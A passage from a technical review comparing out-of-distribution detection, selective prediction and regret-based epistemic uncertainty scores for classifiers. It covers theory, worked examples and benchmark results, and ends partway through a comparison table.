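A hypothetical example shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives clear photographs (group A), blurred and ambiguous ones (group B), and photographs of unusual-looking animals such as hairless cats (group C). Most OOD photographs look like those in group C.

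| | A: clear | B: ambiguous | C: rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ID inputs | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Share of OOD inputs | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Density ratio (OOD share divided by ID share) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 90 |
| Conditional risk (error rate on ID inputs) | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate of the best possible classifier | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| Regret (avoidable error rate) | 1% | 0% | 10% |

The density ratio ranks the groups C, B, A from most to least suspicious. The conditional risk ranks them B, C, A, and the regret ranks them C, A, B.

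### The best score for each task

For OOD detection, the best score is the density ratio $p(x|o)/p(x|i)$. Paplhám and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Let $g^*(x)$ be 1 if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be any other detector. Then at every input

$$\big(g^*(x)-g(x)\big)\big(p(x|o)-\tau\,p(x|i)\big)\;\geq\;0$$

because $g^*$ flags exactly the inputs for which the second bracket is positive. Adding this up over all inputs gives

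$$\text{caught by } g^* - \text{caught by } g \;\geq\; \tau\,\big(\text{false alarms of } g^* - \text{false alarms of } g\big)$$

where each term is a share of the OOD or ID inputs. If $g$ raises no more false alarms than $g^*$, it cannot catch more OOD inputs. The same holds at every threshold, so no score has a higher AUROC or a lower FPR95 than the density ratio. The proof does not involve the labels or the classifier.

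The threshold depends on how common OOD inputs are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, count both kinds of mistake equally and flag an input when its density ratio exceeds the number of ID inputs per OOD input. If one input in 20 is OOD, the threshold is 19, and only group C's ratio exceeds it. If one in 1,000 is OOD, the threshold is 999 and the best detector flags nothing, because even a photograph in group C has only an 8% chance of being OOD. The ranking of the groups is the same in both cases.

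For selective prediction, the best score is the conditional risk. This result is known as Chow's rule and dates from 1970. Accepting an input costs the expected loss of the prediction, and abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$, so the classifier should abstain whenever the first cost is higher. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, Zhu and colleagues' version accepts an input when

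$$\max_y\,p(y|x) \;\geq\; 1-c$$

This uses the true label probabilities and assumes that the classifier predicts the most probable label. A real classifier may predict a different label, and its risk is then 1 minus the true probability of that label. With $c = 0.2$, the classifier abstains only on group B, and with $c = 0.05$ it also abstains on group C. The decision does not depend on how rare the input is.

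For finding avoidable error, the best score is the regret, which is the risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) proves that a model penalized only for avoidable loss should abstain when its expected regret exceeds the penalty for abstaining. The argument is the same input-by-input comparison as Chow's. This rule makes sense if the alternative to the model is an expert who makes only unavoidable mistakes. Passing a hopelessly blurred photograph to that expert gains nothing, but passing on group C removes all the errors there.

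Regret also depends on the loss. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under log loss but zero under a loss that counts only wrong labels, because the model still predicts the more probable class.

The next table applies each ranking to all three tasks in the invented example. In the last two columns, the classifier abstains on the 20% of ID inputs ranked most suspicious. Without abstaining, its error rate is 11.7%, of which 0.89 percentage points are avoidable.

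| Ranking by | AUROC for OOD inputs | Error rate on accepted inputs | Avoidable error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 96.0% | 2.6% | 0.99% |
| Conditional risk | 78.0% | 2.1% | 1.11% |
| Regret | 93.0% | 14.0% | 0.75% |

Each score performs best at its own task. Ranking inputs by regret makes selective prediction worse than not abstaining at all, because the classifier rejects clear photographs while keeping every blurred one. But a score can also work well for a task where another score is best. Regret detects OOD inputs almost as well as the density ratio, and the density ratio is nearly as good as the conditional risk for selective prediction.

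Regret is not the best guide to choosing which inputs to label either, although researchers often test epistemic uncertainty on that task. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best single input to label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's error over all inputs, whereas regret describes the current model's error at one input. Group C has the highest regret, but the group is so small that removing all its avoidable errors would lower the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.79 points for group A.

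### Examples in one dimension

Zhu and colleagues use two classes on a line to explain why confidence is a decent detector and where it fails. Suppose the classes are equally common and normally distributed around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly along the line. The last column compares each density ratio with the ratio at the centre of a class.

| Input | Confidence | ID density | Relative density ratio |
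|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the centre of a class | 0.9997 | 0.199 | 1 |
| 0, midway between the classes | 0.50 | 0.054 | 3.7 |
| 6, beyond both classes | above 0.9999 | 0.00007 | about 3,000 |

Confidence and the density ratio both indicate that an input midway between the classes may be OOD, so a detector based on confidence can flag OOD inputs that fall between the classes. Beyond the classes, confidence is highest where the density ratio is highest, so the detector accepts the inputs it should flag.

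Risk can also be low where inputs are rare and high where they are common. In a regression example from Franc and Paplhám, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the labels have a noise variance of $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$. Noise is lowest at −8, where inputs practically never occur. If abstaining incurs a loss of 1, the optimal predictor under the true distribution makes predictions only for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3 and abstains on the rest because their labels are too noisy. Fewer than one input in a thousand falls in that range. A model trained on ten examples has its lowest epistemic uncertainty near those examples, so a rule based on regret favours the inputs that the optimal predictor rejects.

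Paplhám and colleagues built a more varied problem, with inputs between 0.01 and 1. Near the left end, the true function oscillates quickly and the labels have little noise. Around 0.4, they cut the density of training data to 2% of what it would otherwise be. Near the right end, the labels are very noisy. They trained a regression model on 50 points and calculated the best score for each task exactly, using evenly spread inputs as the OOD distribution. They then selected the 20% of inputs that ranked highest on each score.

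The conditional risk selected inputs in the noisy region, the regret selected inputs where the model's curve was wrong, and the density ratio selected inputs where training data were sparse. Of all the inputs selected by risk or regret, 26% were selected by both (a Jaccard index of 0.26), compared with about 11% for two random sets of the same size. For risk and the density ratio, the index was at most 0.01, which is less overlap than expected by chance. The problem was designed to separate the scores, so it shows how far they can diverge but not how far they usually do.

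### When the scores agree

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Density ratio, risk and regret are not related this way in general, but they can be in a particular problem. In the three-group example, ambiguity makes their rankings differ. If group B had an error rate of 5%, of which 3% was unavoidable, all three scores would rank the groups C, B, A.

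Expected regret, risk and the density ratio can agree fully in a simple regression model if several assumptions hold. *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) considered a model that divides the input space into bins and, in effect, predicts the average training label in each. If a bin contains $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, their average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the true function is constant within each bin, the expected regret under squared error is also $\sigma^2/n$, and the risk is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. If the bins are also the same size, the noise is the same everywhere and OOD inputs are evenly spread, the density ratio is proportional to $1/n$ on average. All three scores then rise as training data become sparser.

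Uneven noise alone can make the density ratio rank bins differently from regret and risk. A bin with 4 labels and a noise variance of 1 has an expected regret of 0.25, while one with 100 labels and a noise variance of 50 has an expected regret of 0.5. The second bin also has the higher risk, but its density ratio is 25 times lower.

Williams and colleagues found that smoother models behave similarly. When they fitted 1,000 points with 16 overlapping bell-shaped functions, the variance due to uncertain weights was roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. They caution that the relationship holds at best where data are dense, and that this variance is much smaller than the label noise there. With 100 labels in a bin, for example, it is only 1% of the noise. The relationship is therefore least reliable in sparse regions, where correct ranking matters most for detection.

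*Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) gives a related result for Bayesian linear regression, in which the predictive variance is high wherever a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs has low density. That Gaussian is centred on zero and may describe the data badly, so uncertainty can be lowest in an empty gap between two clusters, as it can under the definition of distance-awareness behind SNGP.

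The best score also depends on how OOD inputs are distributed. If they are spread evenly over all possible inputs, the density ratio depends only on the ID density, so low density is the ideal detection score. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces this assumption to Bishop's 1994 work. The assumption does not hold for images of house numbers, which PixelCNN++ failed to detect as OOD.

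Zhang and Wischik also work out which OOD distribution would make the entropy of a classifier's prediction, $H(x)$, the ideal score. One answer is

$$p(x|o) \;\propto\; e^{H(x)}\,p(x|i)$$

For the cat-and-dog classifier, the OOD inputs would then be ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, with the most ambiguous ones up to twice as common relative to the clearest. A steeper function of entropy would also work, but it too would only change how common each kind of ID photograph is. Airplanes could appear among the OOD inputs only if they also appeared among the ID inputs.

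### Whether every OOD input is an error anyway

One defence of using a single score is that under semantic shift, when inputs come from classes absent from training, detecting an out-of-distribution (OOD) input also detects an error. If a classifier has no airplane class, any label it gives an airplane is wrong, so detecting the airplane prevents an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue against judging safety monitors by OOD detection, but they accept this point for new classes.

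The remaining difficulty is that the classifier also makes errors on ID inputs. If an input has probability $q$ of coming from a new class, and the classifier's error rate on similar ID inputs is $r$, its prediction is wrong with probability $q + (1-q)\,r$. The table gives this probability for the three groups, assuming all OOD inputs belong to new classes.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | A: clear | B: ambiguous | C: rare |
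|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 50.0% | 17.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.3% | 50.6% | 84.3% |

When one input in 20 is OOD, the chance of an error ranks the groups in the same order as the density ratio, so the defence succeeds. When one in 1,000 is OOD, group B is the most error-prone, and a detector that ranks group C first misses the main source of mistakes. Groups B and C swap ranks when about 0.9% of inputs are OOD. A system that must guard against both kinds of error therefore needs to weigh them against each other, as *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves for several versions of the problem.

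Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They simulated the detector from the true ID and OOD labels and tested it with two network architectures on 27 OOD collections, nine of which contained new classes. Even for new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted every misclassified ID image.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how many OOD inputs the test includes. If ID and OOD inputs are equal in number, the detector catches 93% of errors when the ID error rate is about 7.5%. At that error rate, if only one input in 1,000 were OOD, it would catch just over 1% of errors. Benchmarks with many OOD inputs therefore make detection look more useful for preventing errors than it is where they are rare.

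Under covariate shift, the defence fails because the classifier can be right about an OOD input. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. If the first step counts as OOD, a detector should reject all of those images, although the network labels four in five of them correctly. The images don't become OOD at any obvious step. It is much easier to establish whether the network labels an image correctly, so Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

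The task also affects how an engineer should build a monitor. An OOD detector should treat all the training data as normal, including images that the classifier gets wrong, but a monitor meant to catch errors should not treat those misclassified images as normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed them before fitting a simple monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were right.

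Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether the detector can identify outliers, regardless of what the classifier predicted. Such a test penalizes a detector for flagging a misclassified ID image. For tests on new classes, they propose leaving out the misclassified ID images. Every remaining ID prediction is then right and every OOD prediction is wrong, so finding outliers and finding errors become the same task. This makes the test fair to detectors, but removes the errors that make the two tasks differ in practice.

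Jaeger and colleagues accept that outlier labels are appropriate where there is no classifier to check, as in some kinds of anomaly detection. Detecting outliers can also be worthwhile when there is a classifier. A hospital may want to know that a new scanner has changed its images before any diagnosis goes wrong, and the density ratio is the right score for detecting that change.

### What it means to call a detection score "uncertainty"

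A detection score can reasonably be called uncertainty about whether an input is ID, but it misleads users who take it for what Li and colleagues call label uncertainty. If one input in 20 is OOD, a photograph in group B has a 1.3% chance of being OOD and a 51% chance of getting the wrong label. A user who saw only an uncertainty of 1.3% would trust a prediction that is wrong about half the time.

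Hofman and colleagues advise researchers to choose and report uncertainty measures for a specific objective, and Paplhám and colleagues ask them to state which decision an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should support. The second request applies to feature density, which DDU reports as epistemic uncertainty. If that term means regret, density can stand in for it only under conditions like those in the regression example with bins. Density need not change as the classifier learns, so someone who read it as regret could keep collecting labels for hairless cats after the classifier had learned to recognise them.

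## How methods rank when tested on both tasks

The best score differs from task to task in theory, but the differences could be small in practice. To check this, several research groups have tested the same methods on more than one task.

### Detection scores and ordinary mistakes

Zhu and colleagues measured how well methods designed for OOD detection separate a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones on ID images. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-110, averaged over three runs. LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector during training, ReAct clips large activations, and ODIN combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input.

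| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| LogitNorm | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| Maximum logit | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ReAct | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 69.0% |

None of the six methods beat plain confidence on either dataset with any of the three networks tested, and results were similar on ImageNet. The energy score doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so it did worse only because it ranked them worse. On CIFAR-100, using energy instead of confidence raised the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 8.9% to 12.9%.

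The identity that links energy to confidence suggests that this is because energy also depends on the maximum logit, which may reflect how familiar an image is but seems to be of little help in judging whether its predicted label is right.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) proposes a training method and directly compares the two tasks. The table gives AUROC for four scores from the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The OOD images come from a collection of textures and from WILDS, a group of datasets with naturally occurring shifts.

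| Score | Mistakes on ImageNet | OOD: textures | OOD: WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 86.2% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Entropy | 85.5% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Maximum logit | 77.3% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| Energy | 75.8% | 90.5% | 94.2% |

The methods rank in the opposite order on WILDS from their order on mistakes. Replacing confidence with energy gains 6.5 points on WILDS and 3.3 on textures, but loses 10.4 on mistakes. Entropy is a reasonable compromise, since it loses less than one point on mistakes. The gain from energy also depends on the OOD images being easy to tell apart from ImageNet. On the near-OOD images of OpenOOD v1.5, energy did no better than confidence, so an engineer who expected such inputs and switched to energy would get worse at finding mistakes without getting better at detecting OOD images.

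### Testing against every kind of failure

Jaeger and colleagues argue that detectors should be tested on a classifier's actual failures, and they built the FD-Shifts benchmark to do this. It covers six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and several kinds of shift. Detectors are graded by the classifier's error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table compares two scores for a CIFAR-100 classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

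| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known classes, unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Error rates are high in the last three rows because every prediction for a new class is wrong. The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three new-class tests and worse on everything else. Its error rate on unseen subclasses was more than double that of confidence. These images can have unusual features and still get the right label, as photographs of hairless cats can.

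Across the benchmark, no published method consistently beat confidence, or confidence averaged over dropout samples. Scores designed for OOD detection ranked first mainly on new classes that look very different from the training data. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on which failures a test includes.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that may have distorted earlier comparisons. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, many high confidences round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence for finding mistakes was 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic but 85.9% in 32-bit. The maximum logit avoids this rounding because it skips the softmax, so rounding alone can make it appear better than confidence.

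### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared a wider range of methods, including ensembles, evidential networks and distance scores. They tested nineteen on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of those on ImageNet, where each started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. Many methods can produce several uncertainty scores, so the researchers used whichever score worked best for each task.

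| Task on ImageNet | Main result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance was best; DDU was worst, with an AUROC of 67.5% |
| Finding mistakes on ID images | Two evidential methods were best; most others were within 1.4 AUROC points of an ordinary network |
| Calibration | Last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling greatly improved on an ordinary network |
| Predicting disagreement among human labellers | Nearly all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46; Mahalanobis distance had almost none |

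The evidential methods did well at finding their mistakes but were less accurate. They lost their lead when Mucsányi and colleagues instead measured accuracy on accepted inputs across all levels of coverage. A network can be better at finding its mistakes and still give users more wrong answers because it makes more mistakes overall.

The detection result warrants more caution because the "OOD" images were ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions of severity two on a five-point scale. This is covariate shift, and OpenOOD would treat flagging such images as an error. The corruptions lowered accuracy by 27%, so a warning would still have some value. But the Mahalanobis method was the only one tuned on these corruptions at this severity, and its advantage disappeared at severity three. As in Lee and colleagues' original experiments, much of the method's strength came from tuning on inputs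 like the OOD inputs in the test.

The ranking of methods on one dataset also poorly predicted their ranking on another. Mucsányi and colleagues compared rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for thirteen tasks, and the rank correlation was 0.5 or lower for nine of the tasks.

### Why measuring regret takes repeated labels

These benchmarks measure both avoidable and unavoidable mistakes. Regret is harder to measure because it compares the classifier's prediction with the true label probabilities, and most datasets have only one label per image.

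Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.56 for two photographs, both labelled "cat". Its log loss is 0.58 for each, so the original labels don't distinguish the two predictions. Fifty people then label each photograph. If 28 of them choose "cat" for the first, the classifier's probability matches their share exactly, and its regret, the avoidable part of its loss, is zero. If all fifty choose "cat" for the second, its regret is the full 0.58.

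Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets with repeated human labels. The main one, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the share of people who chose each class as its true probability. These shares are approximations because they reflect what people see in a tiny photograph. Using few labellers also makes regret look larger than it is. For an image that is truly half "cat" and half "dog", a classifier that predicts exactly those probabilities would appear to have an average regret of about 0.12 with five labels and 0.01 with fifty. The measured regret also includes errors that more data might not remove, such as those caused by an unsuitable network.

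The comparison covers fourteen methods and uses each one's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the score for every task. Regret is measured as the average avoidable loss on accepted inputs over all levels of coverage, rescaled so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. All the images in this test are in-distribution, so the results can't show whether a score that finds avoidable errors on images of cats would also detect an airplane as out-of-distribution.

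### Results on CIFAR-10H

The table shows six of the fourteen methods, with their ranks in brackets. SWAG samples networks from a Gaussian fitted to snapshots of the weights taken during training, and NatPN is a density-based method related to evidential networks. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and the far-OOD images from OpenOOD v1.5.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Regret under log loss |
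|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.2% (1) | 92.9% (2) | 0.48 (8) |
| DDU | 89.9% (2) | 93.5% (1) | 0.44 (5) |
| Evidential network | 86.1% (5) | 89.1% (6) | 0.15 (1) |
| SWAG | 82.2% (11) | 83.6% (12) | 0.25 (2) |
| SNGP | 81.6% (12) | 85.2% (11) | 0.37 (3) |
| NatPN | 25.6% (14) | 21.9% (14) | 1.86 (14) |

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Without NatPN, which came last at both tasks, the correlations calculated from the published ranks fall to −0.03 and −0.20.

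Random variation in training does not explain the disagreement, because rankings from different random seeds on the same task had correlations above 0.9 for both regret and OOD detection. The small number of methods is a bigger limitation. With only fourteen, a correlation below about 0.53 cannot be distinguished from zero, so the data do not rule out a modest relationship. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The methods ranked sixth to tenth on near-OOD detection were only one AUROC point apart.

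A method can rank well for regret and still have high regret. The evidential network was best at ranking its own avoidable errors, but before rescaling, its average avoidable loss on accepted inputs was 0.81, the highest of all fourteen methods, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. The ensemble was also more accurate, at 95.9% against 90.3%.

Regret and selective prediction ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. For these particular classifiers, about 69% of the expected log loss was avoidable, and images with high conditional risk nearly always had high regret too. Any score that was good at finding high-risk images was therefore also good at finding high-regret ones.

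The choice of loss affects the rankings about as much as the choice of task, so a claim that a method estimates regret well means little unless it names the loss. Regret's correlation with OOD detection was 0.34 for near-OOD and 0.22 for far-OOD images under squared error, and 0.53 and 0.34 under zero-one loss. The regret rankings under log loss, squared error and zero-one loss correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.25 to 0.44. The evidential network fell from first under log loss to thirteenth under squared error, and DDU rose from fifth under log loss to first under zero-one loss.

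For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ranked log-loss regret better than the epistemic estimate did, though often by a small margin. With the deep ensemble, for example, expected entropy (aleatoric) scored 0.45 and mutual information (epistemic) scored 0.48, where lower is better. The ensemble's gap was much larger under zero-one loss, with 0.07 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.35 for the epistemic one. This is probably because the ensemble's members usually agree on the label, so the epistemic estimate is zero for most images and can't rank them against each other.

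### Results on other datasets

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on DCIC, a group of small image datasets with subjects such as plankton, trees and turkeys, and on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with many people's guesses of each person's age. The training images in these datasets also have several labels each, so they could train each method either on the full spread of labels or on one label per image. The DCIC figures are medians over the datasets where different random seeds gave similar regret rankings.

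| Dataset and training labels | Regret and OOD detection | Regret and selective prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one label | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.96 |
| DCIC, one label | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, all answers | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL, one label | 0.17 near, 0.02 far | 0.90 |
| APPA-REAL, all answers | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | 0.92 |

Regret and OOD detection agreed most on APPA-REAL, but only when models were trained on all the answers for each face. With one label per face, the agreement almost disappeared, although the images and tests were the same.

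Training on all the answers had the opposite effect on regret and selective prediction, at least on DCIC. It brings predictions closer to the true probabilities, so less of the remaining risk is avoidable. On one of the tree datasets, only 23% of the risk was avoidable after this training, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. The rankings may therefore agree less as classifiers improve.

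DDU's results show how much the choice of OOD images can matter. On DCIC, where each dataset's OOD images came from the other datasets, DDU had the best average AUROC of fifteen methods (92.1%) when trained on all the answers. But it ranked fourteenth on regret, with a score of 0.95, barely better than random. On APPA-REAL, where the far-OOD images were ordinary ImageNet and Places365 photographs, its AUROC was 22.3%, the worst of any method.

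The near-OOD images for APPA-REAL were faces of drawings, dolls and animals, for which no apparent age makes sense. No method had an AUROC above 67.5% on them. A linear classifier using the same features, trained on examples of both APPA-REAL and near-OOD images, separated the two with an AUROC of 98%. But it also reached 94% when the near-OOD images were replaced with photographs of real people from the same web source as the dolls and drawings. Much of the difference between the two groups is therefore the style of the collection, which a detector of semantic shift should ignore.

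Paplhám and colleagues also used the datasets to test whether regret is a good guide to which images to label next. On DCIC, choosing images by true regret led to lower accuracy than choosing them by a standard score from the same network in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, with all answers available, true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but the method's own uncertainty estimate did even better for ten of them.

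### Whether correlated estimates are a failure

Twelve of the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested produce separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45. They concluded that the estimates fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

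Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between unavoidable risk and regret was 0.87 under log loss. If a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images, accurate estimates of the two should also be correlated.

The reply weakens the original argument, especially since Mucsányi and colleagues got their limit of 0.45 by comparing human disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates. If those estimates were poor, the limit could be too low. But 0.87 is not typical either. On the DCIC datasets, the true correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 with one training label per image, and from −0.16 to 0.62 with all the answers. Neither group measured true regret on ImageNet, so it is unknown how much of the correlation there is justified.

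Jaeger and colleagues' results, which don't rely on correlations, support the view that the estimates fail to separate lack of knowledge from ambiguity. If mutual information measured lack of knowledge and expected entropy measured ambiguity, mutual information should do better on new classes and expected entropy on ID images. With Monte Carlo dropout, expected entropy was generally better on ID images, but mutual information had no corresponding advantage under distribution shift. When a CIFAR-10 classifier received images of house numbers, the average error rate on accepted inputs was 45.3% with mutual information and 42.9% with expected entropy.

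## Using both scores in one decision to predict or abstain

A system that has to guard against both new classes and ordinary mistakes can use one score for each. The simplest way to combine them is to abstain if the detection score is above a threshold, which marks the input as unfamiliar, and otherwise trust the classifier's probabilities. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) calls this rule "reject or classify" and describes it as the most common approach. Engineers often set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the detection score on held-out ID data, so the system abstains on the most unfamiliar 5% of ID inputs.

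Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz find three faults in this rule. First, it never weighs the two kinds of evidence against each other, so it rejects a hairless cat with unusual features even if the classifier has strong evidence that it is a cat. Second, the probability of "unknown" jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which makes it badly calibrated. Third, the detection score may rise too slowly on OOD inputs, and the rule has no way to correct the score's scale.

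### Adding an "unknown" output

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), gives the classifier one more output. It takes four steps:

1. Compute the detection score $u(x)$ on held-out ID inputs.
2. Relabel the 5% of inputs with the highest scores as "unknown".
3. Fit a non-linear function $\tau$ that turns $u(x)$ into an extra logit, by minimising the cross-entropy on the relabelled data. The class logits $z_k$, which already include temperature scaling, stay fixed.
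4. For a new input, apply softmax to the class logits and the extra logit together.

The probability of "unknown" is then

$$p_{\text{unknown}}(x) = \frac{e^{\tau(u(x))}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\tau(u(x))}}$$

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier outputs logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". An unknown logit of −3 gives "unknown" a probability of 0.006, and an unknown logit of 3 gives it 0.71. If the logit for "cat" were 6 instead of 2, an unknown logit of 3 would give "unknown" a probability of only 0.05. Strong evidence for "cat" can therefore keep the classifier from rejecting the hairless cat.

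CCU also merges familiarity into the class probabilities, but it shares the missing probability equally among the known classes. A separate "unknown" output can distinguish an unfamiliar airplane from a blurred cat. It does not measure ambiguity, however, because the sum $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ depends on how large the class logits are, not on how evenly they are split. Class logits of 5 and 5 with an unknown logit of 3 give "unknown" a probability of only 0.06, although the two classes are equally likely. To abstain on such inputs, an engineer still has to check the largest class probability, which is 0.47 in this example.

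The table compares the two rules on ImageNet. The detection score is KNN, the average distance from an input's features to those of its nearest neighbours in a held-out set. For OOD images, the error rate is the share that the system labels instead of rejecting.

| Test images | Error, two-step | Error, U2C | Calibration error, two-step | Calibration error, U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
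| Corrupted ImageNet | 72.7% | 73.7% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 81.4% | 82.1% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| iNaturalist (far-OOD) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 14.6% |

U2C helped on OOD images and slightly hurt on covariate-shifted ones, but the choice of detection score mattered more. With the Mahalanobis distance, the two-step rule had an error rate of 30.8% on NINCO, less than half of U2C's rate with KNN. The rule may have gained part of that advantage by rejecting more images of every kind, because its error rate on ImageNet test images was higher, at 34.1%.

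The unknown label marks unfamiliar ID images, so the fitted probability does not reflect how common OOD inputs are. The label depends only on whether $u(x)$ exceeds the threshold, so a function flexible enough to jump at the threshold would drive the unknown logit towards minus infinity below it and plus infinity above it, reproducing the two-step rule. U2C's softer decisions therefore come from limiting the function's flexibility.

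### Calibrating doubt and disagreement together

An ensemble already contains two kinds of uncertainty, the uncertainty of its individual members and the disagreement between them, and these can be miscalibrated in opposite directions. The members may be too unsure on familiar inputs but disagree too little on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction can't fix both, because it either sharpens every prediction or flattens every prediction.

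Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead. If $f_m(x)$ is the logit vector of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over all $M$ members, the calibrated prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature applied to every member, and $c_2$ scales the members' disagreement around their average. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both constants on held-out data and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss.

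For example, suppose two members both give one photograph a 0.7 probability of "cat", but give another photograph 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 in both cases. With $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 3$, the first average rises to 0.84 and the second falls to 0.51. Temperature scaling of the average would move both to the same value.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models that classify text. It reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. An ensemble of five with JUCAL could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50 members. These are the best cases, but they suggest that recalibrating the disagreement between members can greatly reduce the computation needed.

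JUCAL cannot create disagreement between ensemble members that agree. If every member outputs the same logits for an airplane, $c_2$ has no effect, and a $c_1$ below 1 raises the predicted probability of the wrong label.

### Counting mistakes and OOD inputs as one group

Both methods produce probabilities, but a system that only has to accept or reject an input can have a simpler goal. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines the task as accepting the ID inputs that the classifier gets right and rejecting everything else. Confusing a misclassified ID input with an OOD input then does no harm, since the system should reject both.

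This changes which scores look good. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200 and set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images. The table gives the share of misclassified images and of OOD images wrongly accepted using each score. The OOD figures are averages over nine datasets.

| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
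| Confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
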